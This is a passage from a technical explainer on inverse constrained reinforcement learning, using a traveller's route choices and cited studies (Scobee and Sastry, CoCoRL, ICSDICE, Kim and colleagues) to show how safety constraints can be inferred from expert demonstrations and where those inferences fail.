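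### "Non-critical" does not mean safe

The label "non-critical" means only that the observer does not need a constraint to explain why the expert avoids a pair. The marsh is slow to cross, so the traveller would avoid it whether or not it contained quicksand.

Experiments by Yue and colleagues show that learning algorithms can miss real constraints for this reason. They built four gridworlds with forbidden cells, where a random action replaced the agent's chosen one 5% of the time. They trained an expert that knew the forbidden cells but hid those cells from the learning algorithms. They then scored how well the inferred constraint overlapped with the true one, with 1 being a perfect match. The learned policies eventually performed like the expert in all four gridworlds, but in two the overlap score levelled off below 1. In those two, the algorithms had found the forbidden cells that offered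 a higher reward but missed others that did not affect the expert's best behaviour.

Missing such a cell matters little as long as the task stays the same, because a trained agent that maximizes reward has no reason to go there, though it may still enter while exploring during training. A change of task can give it a reason. If a landslide closes the detour and staying at home brings a reward of 0, an agent whose learned cost function covers only the bridge will enter the marsh for its reward of 4. If there is quicksand in the marsh, the traveller would have stayed at home, but the agent could not have learned of the danger from recordings of the old trips.

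The safety guarantee that Yue and colleagues prove in their 2025 comparison with reward correction does not apply here, because the marsh is not constraint-violating in both tasks. Entering it had an advantage of −5 in the old task, but once the detour is closed, it has an advantage of +4 over staying at home.

A designer could forbid everything the expert did not do. That would keep the agent out of the marsh, but also off every harmless route the expert had no reason to use. Yue and colleagues call this a trivial solution because it achieves safety by giving up reward. After the landslide, the agent would stay at home even if the marsh were an ordinary muddy field. The designer cannot tell from the demonstrations which mistake is worse, and so needs other information, such as a map of the marsh or an expert who can answer questions about it.

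### When the avoided route pays the same

Suppose there is also a footpath with a reward of 9, the same as the detour, and the traveller never uses it. Yue and colleagues treat such ties in two ways in the 2024 version of their paper. In the informal explanation, they write that a policy with the same reward as the expert's must violate the constraint if its trajectory does not overlap with the expert's. But their lemma classes pairs with zero advantage as non-critical, and the formula for hard constraints gives those pairs a cost of zero.

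The later versions agree with the lemma. On their poster for the same work at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Yue and colleagues group equal rewards with lower ones and say that the constraints "may or may not be violated". They also classify zero advantage as non-critical in their 2025 comparison with reward correction.

The stricter rule goes too far, as an empty grid shows. An agent that must move two cells right and two cells up has six equally short paths. An expert who always goes right first and then up is optimal, and nothing in the grid is forbidden. But under the informal rule from 2024, the path that goes up first and then right must violate a constraint, because it earns the same reward as the expert's path and shares only its start and finish.

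Whether avoiding the footpath is evidence of a constraint depends on how experts choose between equally good routes. If an expert may pick one and always take it, avoiding the footpath is no evidence that it is forbidden. A deterministic expert has to do this, because it takes only one action in each state. But if experts choose uniformly at random among the best permitted routes, a traveller allowed to take either the detour or the footpath would miss the footpath on ten trips in a row with probability 1 in 1,024. Ten trips without it would then be strong evidence that it is forbidden.

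Most ICRL algorithms use the maximum entropy model, in which the expert chooses randomly among permitted trajectories, and a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its reward. If the detour and the marsh are the only permitted routes, and each point of reward multiplies a route's probability by $e$ (about 2.72), the traveller takes the marsh on about one trip in 149. The chance of seeing no marsh trip in a thousand would then be only about 0.1%, so seeing none would suggest that the marsh is forbidden.

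This evidence comes entirely from the mistakes the model predicts the expert will make. A more competent traveller would choose the marsh less often even when it was permitted, so their avoiding it would reveal less about whether it was forbidden. The inference about the marsh is therefore only as good as the assumed mistake rate, whereas the inference about the bridge relies on the expert doing well.

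Near-ties are a practical problem whichever rule applies to exact ties. If the bridge were worth 9.01, an error of 0.02 in the assumed reward could reverse the sign of its advantage and turn a constraint-violating pair into a non-critical one. Near-ties also weaken the guarantees for learning from samples, because the error bound in Yue and colleagues has the size of the smallest non-zero advantage in its denominator. If that advantage falls from 1 to 0.01, the number of samples needed to guarantee the same accuracy can grow up to 10,000-fold.

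### Which part of the bridge is to blame?

So far, crossing the bridge has been a single action. Suppose instead that the bridge has three cells, and that the traveller must step onto each in turn to collect the total reward of 10. By the same argument, the crossing as a whole breaks the constraint, so at least one of the three steps must be forbidden. There are eight ways to label three steps as permitted or forbidden, and the traveller's behaviour rules out only the one in which all three are permitted.

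The reward advantage gives a separate number for each step, but each number depends on what the expert would do next, and nobody has seen this expert on the bridge.

If the traveller were placed on the first cell, they might carry on to the other side. In that case, stepping onto the bridge leads to a total of 10 instead of 9, so this step has an advantage of +1 and the later steps have advantages of 0. The test puts the cost on the entrance to the bridge.

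Alternatively, the traveller might turn back from the first cell and take the detour, for a total of 8, but finish the crossing if placed on the middle cell. Then stepping onto the bridge has an advantage of −1, because it only wastes time. Moving from the first cell to the middle one has an advantage of +2, because it raises the total from 8 to 10. The last step has an advantage of 0, and the test assigns the cost to the step to the middle cell.

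In both versions the advantages along the crossing add up to +1, the difference between the bridge and the detour. This follows from a standard identity in reinforcement learning, which holds for any policy $\pi$:

$$J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_E) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A^r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The left side is the extra reward the policy earns over the expert, and the right side adds up the advantages of the pairs the policy uses. A policy that earns more than the expert must therefore use at least one pair with a positive advantage. The expert's demonstrations and the known rewards can determine the total, but not how it divides between steps in states the expert never visited.

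Which step the learned cost falls on matters once the task changes. If only the middle cell is dangerous but the learned cost falls on the entrance, an agent starting from the fork will still stay off the bridge. But if a new task starts from the river, where a staircase leads directly to the middle cell, the agent could reach the dangerous cell without using the entrance.

Yue and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming richer data. Their learner observes an action drawn from the expert's policy in every state it visits, as if it could ask the traveller what to do on the first cell of the bridge. Their exploration algorithms, BEAR and PCSE, decide which states to visit. Yue and colleagues exclude states in which every action would break the constraint, since an expert who obeys the constraint has no policy there.

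An observer with a fixed set of recordings can't ask the expert what it would do in a state it never visited. The usual estimate of the expert's policy is the share of visits to a state on which the expert chose each action. With no visits, this share is zero out of zero, so the observer has to guess the policy there, and a wrong guess also affects estimates for other states. Yue and colleagues bound the resulting error in the advantages, and their bound multiplies the term for mistakes about the expert's policy by $\gamma(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$, which is about 17 for a discount factor of 0.9.

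### Comparing whole trips

An observer who compares total rewards does not need to know the expert's policy in unvisited states. The survey by Liu and colleagues illustrates this with a gridworld in which an agent looks for the shortest path to a goal. With no constraint, the learner takes a direct path. The expert does not, so the algorithm marks a region on the direct path as forbidden. The learner then finds the best path that avoids this region, and the process repeats until the learner's path matches the expert's.

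In every round, the learner picks the highest-reward path that the current constraint permits. As long as the constraint also permits the expert's path, the learner earns at least as much as the expert. If the learner earns strictly more, some part of its path must be forbidden. If the two earn the same, the tie doesn't show whether any of the learner's path is forbidden.

*Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) applies the comparison of total rewards to offline learning, where the algorithm has only existing recordings. Earlier ICRL algorithms commonly let the learner collect unlimited samples by interacting with an environment, which is unrealistic where collecting data is dangerous or expensive. The paper's method, ICSDICE, infers constraints from "superior distributions", which represent policies that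 can earn more reward than the expert.

A distribution here means the share of its time that a policy spends on each state-action pair, with later steps counting for less. Let $\rho(s,a)$ be these shares for some policy and $\rho_E(s,a)$ the shares for the expert. For any cost function that explains the expert,

$$\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,r(s,a) > \sum_{s,a}\rho_E(s,a)\,r(s,a) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,c(s,a) > (1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon.$$

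A policy that earns more than the expert must exceed the budget. (The factor $1-\gamma$ appears because the shares add up to 1.) This result applies the argument from the start of the section to complete policies. It requires no assumption about what the expert would do on the bridge, and it holds even if the expert randomises. For example, an expert who crosses the bridge on a quarter of trips and takes the detour on the rest earns 9.25 on average. A policy that crosses on 26% of trips instead would earn 9.26, so it must exceed the budget.

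An algorithm can find superior distributions without new trials by reweighting the recordings it already has. Suppose that, of 100 recorded trips by various travellers, 60 use the detour, 20 the bridge and 20 the marsh. Giving all the weight to the bridge trips produces a distribution with an average reward of 10, higher than the expert's 9. Distribution correction estimation methods compute such weights for individual state-action pairs. ICSDICE obtains them by solving an optimisation problem that uses the recorded rewards and the expert's preferences.

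A superior distribution can also contain harmless actions. A mixture of 90% bridge and 10% marsh earns 9.4, so it must break the constraint, but the marsh may still be allowed. In this dataset, a distribution is superior only if it has more than five times as many bridge trips as marsh trips. Every superior distribution therefore includes the bridge, and a hard constraint on the bridge alone explains why the expert avoids them all. ICSDICE encourages sparsity, which favours explanations like this that involve few pairs. But sparsity cannot identify which cell of a three-cell bridge is dangerous, because forbidding any one of them would stop the crossing.

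Quan and colleagues report that ICSDICE recovered constraints accurately, outperformed the rival methods and adapted to high-dimensional environments. Their tests included a gridworld and a maze. In their survey, Liu and colleagues place ICSDICE among the methods designed for datasets that cover only part of the environment.

Partial coverage still limits what any such method can learn, because reweighting can't add trips that nobody recorded. If the 20 bridge trips were missing from the dataset, no combination of the remaining trips would earn more than 9. The algorithm would find no better distribution, and so no evidence of a constraint, even if the expert had avoided the bridge on every trip. An offline dataset is therefore more informative if it includes trips by people who broke the rule, or at least separate recordings of each part of the bridge that an algorithm can join together.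 The expert's own recordings contain no violations of a hard constraint, so they give the algorithm only the reward to beat.

One response to missing violations is to simulate them. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* adds data generated with a learned model, so that unsafe decisions can be discovered without trying them on patients. The advantage test then depends on the model as well as on the expert. If the model predicts too good an outcome for a treatment that doctors never use, the treatment will appear better than theirs, and the algorithm will infer that it is forbidden when the doctors had only judged it to be worse.

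## Many constraints fit the same demonstrations

Even a perfect record of the traveller's behaviour does not fully determine the constraint. If the constraint is hard, the observer can conclude that the bridge is forbidden and the detour is permitted, but cannot tell whether the marsh or the footpath is also forbidden. The constraint could forbid the bridge alone, the bridge and the marsh, the bridge and the footpath, or all three. The traveller's behaviour is optimal in all four cases. Each additional route with no more reward than the detour doubles the number of possible constraints, so twenty such routes would allow more than a million.

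In their survey, Liu and colleagues illustrate the same problem on a grid, where three different forbidden regions explain one expert path. Only the central row of forbidden cells accounts for the extra steps the expert takes. Forbidding the top or bottom row as well has little effect on the path.

An algorithm has to return a constraint, so it needs a rule for choosing among those that fit the demonstrations. The rule can be permissive, choosing the constraint that forbids the least, or cautious, choosing the one that forbids the most.

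### Forbid as little as possible

The permissive rule selects the minimal constraint, which forbids as little as possible while still explaining the demonstrations. At the fork, this constraint forbids only the bridge.

Scobee and Sastry needed such a rule because their main criterion, taken literally, leads to the opposite answer. They look for the constraint that makes the demonstrations most probable under the maximum entropy model. If $N$ demonstrations $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N$ all respect a constraint $C$, their probability in a predictable environment is

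$$P(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N \mid C) = \frac{\prod_i e^{r(\tau_i)}}{Z(C)^N}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\tau \text{ permitted by } C} e^{r(\tau)},$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the total reward of a trajectory. The numerator is the same for every such constraint. Forbidding one more trajectory always makes $Z(C)$ smaller, which raises the probability, so the most probable constraint forbids everything that the expert did not do.

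The fork, without the footpath, shows how little the last ban contributes:

| Forbidden routes | Probability of the detour on one trip | Probability of ten detours in a row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | About 2 in a million |
| Bridge | 99.3% | 93.5% |
| Bridge and marsh | 100% | 100% |

Banning the bridge adds about 1.31 to the log probability of each trip, and banning the marsh adds about 0.007. A designer can therefore keep the first ban and drop the second by requiring each ban to improve the fit by some minimum amount. Scobee and Sastry do this with a greedy algorithm and a threshold of 0.1, which would ban the bridge but not the marsh.

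The threshold has to apply to the gain per trip. If the designer set a fixed penalty of 1 for each forbidden route and compared it with the gain over all trips, 149 recordings of the detour would be enough to ban the marsh. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by using a measure of fit that does not depend on the number of demonstrations. Another remedy they mention is to consider only constraints from a prepared list of plausible ones.

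In their experiments, the algorithm missed some true constraints and inferred some false ones. In a 9-by-9 gridworld, the agent had to travel from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, and one of the true constraints banned diagonal moves up and to the left. The algorithm missed that ban because the agent would rarely make such a move anyway. In another experiment, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor, which the researchers divided into cells one foot square. The algorithm detected the obstacle but marked only some of its cells, because ruling those out already made visits to the others unlikely. It also marked three cells where there was no obstacle. With a lower threshold, the algorithm could have found the missing cells, at the risk of adding more false ones.

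"As little as possible" also depends on what counts as one ban. Scobee and Sastry count a ban on one action everywhere as one constraint, just like a ban on one cell. In a 9-by-9 grid, banning the diagonal move can rule out dozens of state-action pairs, while banning a cell rules out only the actions available there. A minimal constraint also need not be unique, as in the three-cell bridge.

In continuous spaces there are no separate cells to count, so algorithms penalise the total amount of cost instead. The neural-network method of Anwar and colleagues learns a feasibility function $\phi(s,a)$, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that a state-action pair is permitted. The probability that a whole trajectory is permitted is the product of these numbers. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the method adds a sparsity term based on

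$$\Big|\,1 - \prod_{(s,a)\in\tau}\phi(s,a)\,\Big|,$$

averaged over trajectories from the learner and the expert. The term is zero when the whole trajectory is permitted. Three steps that each have a feasibility of 0.9 give a product of 0.729 and a penalty of 0.271, so the network has a reason to raise these values unless lowering them helps to explain the expert.

### Permit only mixtures of demonstrated behaviour

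The cautious rule treats unseen behaviour as unsafe, so at the fork it forbids everything except the detour. Applied literally, it would be useless in most tasks, because no agent repeats an expert's trajectory exactly. Lindner and colleagues give a more flexible version, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), which compares policies by a few summary numbers.

These numbers come from features, which are measurable properties of a state-action pair, such as whether a car is over the speed limit. With $d$ features, $f(s,a)$ is a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1. The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals of these numbers that it accumulates on average:

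$$f(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t f(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Lindner and colleagues assume that each unknown cost function is a weighted sum of the features, $c(s,a) = w\cdot f(s,a)$. The expected cost of a policy is then $J_c(\pi) = w\cdot f(\pi)$, so two policies with the same feature expectations have the same cost, whatever the weights are. The method has three steps:

1. Calculate the feature expectations of each demonstrated policy. Each policy becomes a point in a space with $d$ dimensions.
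2. Take the convex hull of these points, which is the smallest region that contains all of them and every weighted average of them. In two dimensions, it is the shape a rubber band makes when stretched around the points.
3. Describe the flat sides of the hull by linear inequalities. Each inequality gives one cost function and one budget, and an ordinary constrained reinforcement learning algorithm can then maximise any new reward within them.

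Suppose there are two features, speeding and driving too close to another car, and each feature expectation is the share of driving time spent doing it. A careful driver does neither (0, 0), a fast driver speeds 20% of the time (0.2, 0), and a tailgater drives too close 20% of the time (0, 0.2). The hull of these points is the triangle where the two shares add up to at most 0.2. In the inferred CMDP, each moment of speeding and each moment of tailgating has a cost of 1, and the budget is 0.2.

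A new policy at (0.1, 0.05) is inside the triangle. It is a mixture of one half fast driver, one quarter tailgater and one quarter careful driver. Its cost is the same weighted average of the three drivers' costs, whatever the true cost function is. If none of the drivers exceeds the budget, the new policy cannot exceed it either.

The safety guarantee rests entirely on that argument, which requires every demonstrated policy to be safe, the costs to be linear in known features, and the feature expectations to be exact. The demonstrators need not be optimal, and their rewards can be unknown. If the feature expectations are estimated from recorded trips, the guarantee is only that, with high probability, the average cost exceeds the budget by at most a small amount. Halving that amount requires four times as many trips from each demonstrator. Because the guarantee concerns average cost, a policy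 within the hull may still have individual trips with a high cost.

Staying within the hull guarantees safety but can also rule out good behaviour. If the true rule limits speeding and tailgating to 20% each, a policy at (0.15, 0.15) is safe, but the triangle excludes it because its shares add up to 0.3, above the triangle's limit of 0.2. Adding a reckless driver at (0.2, 0.2) would extend the hull to the full square, which includes this policy.

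If the careful driver is missing from the data, the method would even exclude careful driving. The hull of the fast driver, the tailgater and the reckless driver does not contain (0, 0), so an agent would have to spend at least 20% of its time speeding or tailgating. The method does not assume that less speeding is safer, so a designer who knows this would have to add that assumption.

Lindner and colleagues prove that the hull is still the largest set of policies that the demonstrations can guarantee to be safe. Any policy outside it breaks some possible constraint that all the demonstrators respect. Knowing the demonstrators' rewards would not change this. The true limits could still coincide with the hull, since a demonstrator who earns the most reward within wider limits also earns the most within the hull. Known rewards can show that an unseen policy is forbidden, but they cannot by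 themselves show that one is permitted.

Some policies outside the hull are certainly unsafe, provided the demonstrators are optimal for linear rewards and are not all indifferent between the options. Suppose the data include all four drivers. The reckless driver could have tailgated less, like the fast driver, or sped less, like the tailgater, but did neither. That driver's reward therefore doesn't fall with more speeding or more tailgating, and it rises with at least one of them. A policy that does each 30% of the time would earn the reckless driver more, so it must break the constraint. The data don't settle whether a policy at (0.3, 0.1) is safe. Lindner and colleagues suggest that an algorithm could use such undecided policies to choose which demonstrations to ask for next.

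### How CoCoRL performed

In the 10-by-10 gridworlds where penalties from inverse reinforcement learning failed, CoCoRL always returned safe policies, and their reward approached the highest reward possible for a safe policy as the number of demonstrations grew. It also returned safe policies when Lindner and colleagues changed the goals, and when they trained it with a 20% chance of random movement and tested it with none.

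They compared CoCoRL with an idealised form of imitation, which stores all the demonstrated policies and picks the best one for each new reward. In the gridworlds, imitation did exactly as well as CoCoRL until the environment changed, and then imitation became unsafe. The two methods matched before the change because, if the reward is also linear in the features, the best point of a hull is always at a corner, and each corner is one of the demonstrated policies.

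Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, object that this approach makes the learner replay old behaviour and so prevents it from generalising meaningfully. The gridworld results support this objection when the features record everything the agent does. A narrower choice of features avoided the problem in the driving experiment, where Lindner and colleagues built the hull from only four features, each limited to a share of steps: speeding (20%), driving too close (20%), colliding (5%) and leaving the road (10%). Direction of travel was not among the features, so the hull did not restrict it, and agents learned to drive straight across an intersection from demonstrations of left and right turns. Imitation did much worse on this task because no demonstrator had driven straight.

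Choosing a narrow set of features builds prior knowledge into the method, because the designer has to decide which properties could matter for safety. Lindner and colleagues write that the method also works with all the features, but needs more demonstrations, and more varied ones, to learn that the extra features are harmless.

CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high rewards in the driving simulator. With fewer, the optimiser sometimes failed to find a policy inside the hull, and the algorithm switched to a default controller that stopped before the intersection and earned no reward. Every policy it did find inside the hull was safe, including when the demonstrations came from traffic with defensive drivers and the agent then met aggressive ones. The experiments used five random seeds in each setting.

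### Weighing the two rules

The minimal constraint usually starts small and grows as the observer finds more rewards that experts passed up, while the cautious constraint starts by forbidding almost everything and shrinks as experts demonstrate a wider range of behavior. The true constraint often lies between them, and more recordings of the same trip don't narrow the gap.

The cautious rule's mistakes are also easier to notice. A car that waits at an intersection because the hull is too small loses reward, but its designer can see the problem and collect more demonstrations. If the constraint is too permissive, the designer may not notice until the car meets the hazard. This favours the cautious rule when an accident would be irreversible, but only if the agent has a safe alternative. Stopping was safe in the simulator, but it might not be on a motorway, and a controller that always stops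 would then need its own safety case.

The cautious rule is hard to justify when mistakes do little harm or when experts have shown only a small part of what is acceptable. An agent limited to the detour would not take a better road that opened after the demonstrations were recorded.

### Experts with different goals

Demonstrations from several tasks narrow down the possible constraints, provided the tasks have different rewards and share the same constraint. Suppose the traveller is also a birdwatcher, and on birdwatching trips the reward is 12 for the marsh, 10 for the bridge and 9 for the detour. Any number of ordinary trips would leave it unclear whether the marsh is permitted, but a birdwatching trip can show this. If the traveller goes through the marsh, it is permitted. If the traveller takes the detour, the marsh must be forbidden, by the same argument as for the bridge.

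A place that experts avoid under many different rewards is therefore more likely to be forbidden, but the evidence comes mainly from tasks in which going there would have increased the reward. Suppose the bridge is closed and the marsh route has a reward one point higher than the detour. Under the maximum entropy model, a traveller free to use the marsh would avoid it on a single trip about 27% of the time and on three trips about 2% of the time, so three avoided trips are strong evidence that the marsh is forbidden. If the marsh route's reward is instead five points lower than the detour's, the same traveller would avoid it on all three trips about 98% of the time, so avoiding it is almost no evidence of a constraint.

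Kim and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm. They assume that the observer knows the reward $r_i$ of each of $K$ tasks and has demonstrations from an expert $\pi_E^i$ for each. Their starting point is the nested problem that Hugessen and colleagues later simplified. With several tasks, it becomes

$$\max_{c}\ \min_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K}\ \max_{\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K \ge 0}\ \sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[\,J_{r_i-\lambda_i c}(\pi_E^i) - J_{r_i-\lambda_i c}(\pi_i)\,\big].$$

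Each task has its own learner policy $\pi_i$ and multiplier $\lambda_i$, but all tasks share one cost function $c$. The separate multipliers let $c$ produce a different penalty in each task, so the proof by Lindner and colleagues that a shared penalty may not exist does not apply here.

In each round, the algorithm trains a learner for every task under the current cost function. It then uses the pooled behaviour from all tasks to update the cost function, so that costs are high where the learners go and low where the experts go. It chooses only among cost functions that keep every expert within the budget.

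If the traveller makes both ordinary and birdwatching trips, and uses the marsh for birdwatching, the algorithm can start with no costs. The learners then cross the bridge on ordinary trips and visit the marsh on birdwatching trips. They differ from the traveller only in crossing the bridge, so the algorithm puts a cost on the bridge. In the next round, the learners take the same routes as the traveller.

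Ordinary trips alone could have produced a stricter constraint. Kim and colleagues point out that an entropy bonus makes the learner visit every reachable state at least occasionally, which pushes the algorithm to forbid everywhere the expert did not go. At the fork, such a learner would sometimes enter the marsh, and a cost there would widen the difference between learner and expert. Birdwatching trips rule out that cost, because it would put the expert over the budget. Kim and colleagues say Scobee and Sastry's method forbids all untaken behaviour, though Scobee and Sastry describe this failure themselves and limit the constraint to prevent it.

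### What the method guarantees

For a single task, Kim and colleagues set the budget equal to the expert's cost. They prove that at least one of the cost functions found during training leads to a policy that gets at least as much reward as the expert and whose true cost exceeds the expert's by at most $\bar{\epsilon}T$, where $T$ is the number of steps in a trajectory and $\bar{\epsilon}$ is the average regret. Regret measures how much worse the algorithm's successive cost functions separated the learner from the expert than the best fixed cost function would have.

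The reward half of the guarantee holds because the expert's own policy always fits the budget, so the best policy within the budget earns at least as much reward. For the cost half, if the learners kept incurring more true cost than the expert, the true cost function would have separated them from the expert better than the algorithm's choices did, and the regret would be large. This can't continue indefinitely, because standard methods for updating the cost function reduce the average regret towards zero over the rounds.

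The proof assumes that the true cost function is among the candidates, that the inner algorithm solves each constrained problem, and that the experts' average costs are known exactly. It also assumes that the experts are safe, but not that they are optimal.

Guarantees for new tasks require more assumptions. If tasks are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and the observer has seen enough of them, the learned constraint gives policies that on average nearly match the experts in both reward and true cost. The number of tasks needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints. Because the guarantee is an average over tasks, it can hold even if the algorithm misses a constraint that rarely matters. If entering the marsh raises the reward on only one trip in ten thousand, an algorithm could satisfy the guarantee without learning whether the marsh is forbidden.

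Recovering the true constraint everywhere is much harder. The condition Kim and colleagues give requires as many distinct optimal experts as there are state-action pairs, all using their full budget. A 10-by-10 grid with four actions would require 400 experts. They argue that exact recovery is the wrong goal, since an agent only needs a correct constraint where some reward might lead it.

### An ant, two limits and a maze

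Kim and colleagues first tested the single-task version on a simulated four-legged "ant" that earns reward for moving forward. One experiment limited its speed and another kept it on one side of a sloping line. They gave the algorithm 20 expert trajectories and specified that the constraint was a linear function of speed or position. The table compares its results after ten rounds, averaged over three random seeds, with those of a version of Chou and colleagues' earlier method.

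| Constraint | Method | Error in the learned constraint | Reward compared with the expert | True cost compared with the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Kim and colleagues | 0.000 | 72 higher | 134 lower |
| Position | Chou and colleagues, rebuilt | 0.311 | 385 lower | 1,958 higher |
| Speed | Kim and colleagues | 0.006 | 47 higher | 22 higher |
| Speed | Chou and colleagues, rebuilt | 0.246 | 28 higher | 135 higher |

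The new method recovered both constraints almost exactly, although its speed-limited policy was slightly less safe than the expert. The comparison is less informative about the older method because Kim and colleagues had to change it substantially. Its way of sampling better trajectories was impractical for runs of more than 1,000 steps, so they replaced it with a reinforcement learning search, and they replaced its exact solver with a regression. When they added random noise to the expert's actions, the new method no longer recovered the constraints exactly, but its policies still earned more reward than the noisy expert and were just as safe.

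In the multi-task experiment, the ant could walk through the walls of a maze, but each step inside a wall incurred a cost of 1. Each of the ten tasks had a different goal in the right-hand column, and the learners trained without access to the true walls. After one round, they matched the experts in reward and violations across the ten tasks, and further rounds recovered most of the maze.

The network trained on demonstrations from only one task learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten separate constraints and then combining them by average or maximum also failed. The maximum may do badly because it keeps every ban. In the fork example, a strict constraint learned from ordinary trips bans the marsh, one learned from birdwatching trips bans the detour, and their maximum bans both. Training on all the tasks together avoids this because each expert's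 route is evidence against the false walls that the other tasks would suggest.

The maze results cover only the ten tasks that supplied the demonstrations, so they do not measure how well an agent using the recovered walls would perform with a new goal.

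## Computing a constraint from demonstrations

Many constraints can fit the same demonstrations, so an algorithm needs a way to score candidates and a way to search through them. Most ICRL algorithms follow Scobee and Sastry in scoring a constraint by how probable it makes the demonstrations.

### Scoring a constraint by its likelihood

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a constraint $C$ given the demonstrations is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the demonstrations under $C$. Scobee and Sastry give every candidate the same prior, so only the second factor distinguishes them. This factor is zero if $C$ forbids even one demonstration. Of the remaining constraints, the most probable has the smallest $Z(C)$, the sum of $e^{r(\tau)}$ over all trajectories that $C$ permits.

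Each ban reduces $Z(C)$ by the weight of the trajectories it removes. Dividing this weight by the total with no bans turns it into a probability, and the problem becomes

$$\max_{C}\; P_0(\text{trajectories forbidden by } C) \quad \text{subject to } C \text{ permitting every demonstration},$$

where $P_0$ describes an expert who faces no unknown constraint. The best constraint therefore forbids the trips that such an expert would make most often. At the fork, an unconstrained traveller would cross the bridge on 73.0% of trips, take the detour on 26.8% and the marsh on 0.2%, so the bridge is by far the most valuable ban.

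Banning the marsh as well adds only 0.007 to the log probability of each trip, but the gain accumulates. An observer who starts with a 1% belief that the marsh is also forbidden would raise it to about 2% after 100 trips without a marsh visit, and to 89% after 1,000.

These figures assume that the traveller makes mistakes at the rate the model predicts, which depends on the scale of the reward. The full model weights each trajectory by $e^{\beta r(\tau)}$, where $\beta$ measures how closely the expert pursues reward. An expert with $\beta = 0$ acts at random, and one with a very large $\beta$ optimises almost perfectly. Scobee and Sastry drop $\beta$ by assuming that the reward already has the right scale, which in the fork example means $\beta = 1$. If $\beta$ were 2, a traveller free to use the marsh would do so about once in 22,000 trips, so a thousand trips without a visit would be almost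 no evidence of a ban. If $\beta$ were 0.3, the same traveller would use it on 18% of trips, and twenty trips without a visit would be strong evidence.

### Adding one ban at a time

A direct search over all combinations of bans is impractical, because each new candidate doubles the number of combinations. Scobee and Sastry instead build the constraint from single bans on a state, an action or a feature of the environment. (For the volunteers who walked round an obstacle, they considered only bans on cells of the floor, since they assumed that people could move freely in any direction.) Their greedy algorithm repeats four steps:

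1. Calculate how a noisy expert would behave under the nominal reward and the bans found so far.
2. For each remaining candidate, calculate the share of this expert's trajectories that the ban would remove. Discard any candidate that would forbid a demonstration.
3. Select the candidate that removes the largest share.
4. Measure how much the ban improves the match between predicted and demonstrated trajectories. If the improvement is at or below a threshold, stop without adding the ban. Otherwise, add it and return to step 1.

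Step 2 requires a modified version of an existing algorithm for maximum entropy models. The original calculates the average number of times a trajectory visits a state, so a trajectory that stays in one cell for ten steps counts ten times. Scobee and Sastry count a trajectory once if it visits the state at all, because banning the state removes the whole trajectory however many times it visits.

In step 4, the algorithm measures the match with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. If every demonstration takes the detour, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the detour's predicted probability. Banning the bridge reduces it from 1.315 to 0.007. Banning the marsh could reduce it by at most 0.007 more, which is below the threshold of 0.1, so the algorithm stops.

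This measure does not depend on the number of trips, so the algorithm ignores the accumulating evidence about the marsh. That is sensible if the predicted mistake rate is unreliable, but it means the algorithm can omit a ban that its own probability model strongly supports.

Choosing the best single ban in each round may not produce the best combination. Scobee and Sastry use a known result about covering problems to limit the loss. After two rounds, the chosen bans remove at least 75% of the probability that the best pair would remove. After three rounds, the guarantee is about 70% of what the best three would remove, and it never falls below 63% however many rounds follow.

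In the 9-by-9 gridworld from the previous section, the algorithm used 100 demonstrations and found a banned feature, then a banned action, then a banned state. The researchers also varied the number of demonstrations and the threshold, averaging ten random draws for each setting. More demonstrations reduced the share of false bans, and lower thresholds increased it. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predicted behaviour matched the data closely, but many of the inferred bans were false.

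A single violation in the data can prevent the method from inferring a correct constraint. If one trip in a thousand crosses the bridge, every constraint that forbids the bridge gives the data a probability of zero, so step 2 discards it. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method needs demonstrations without violations.

### From a list of bans to a neural network

The greedy algorithm needs a list of candidates, but a robot whose position and joint angles vary continuously has no finite list of states. Anwar and colleagues replace the list with the feasibility function $\phi_\theta(s,a)$, a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$. Writing $\phi_\theta(\tau)$ for the product of its values along a trajectory, the average log probability of $N$ demonstrations is

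$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[r(\tau_i) + \log \phi_\theta(\tau_i)\big] - \log \int e^{r(\tau)}\phi_\theta(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

The integral plays the part of $Z(C)$, except that a trajectory can now be partly permitted. Training requires the gradient of this expression, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect it. The first term is easy to differentiate. In the second, the derivative of the integral weights each trajectory by $e^{r(\tau)}\phi_\theta(\tau)$ divided by the total, which is exactly the probability that the learner policy $\pi_\theta$ produces that trajectory under the current constraint. The result is

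$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta \log\phi_\theta(\tau_i) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\phi_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

The gradient is the expert's average minus the learner's. Training raises the feasibility of actions the expert takes more often than the learner, lowers the feasibility of actions the learner takes more often, and stops when the two averages are equal.

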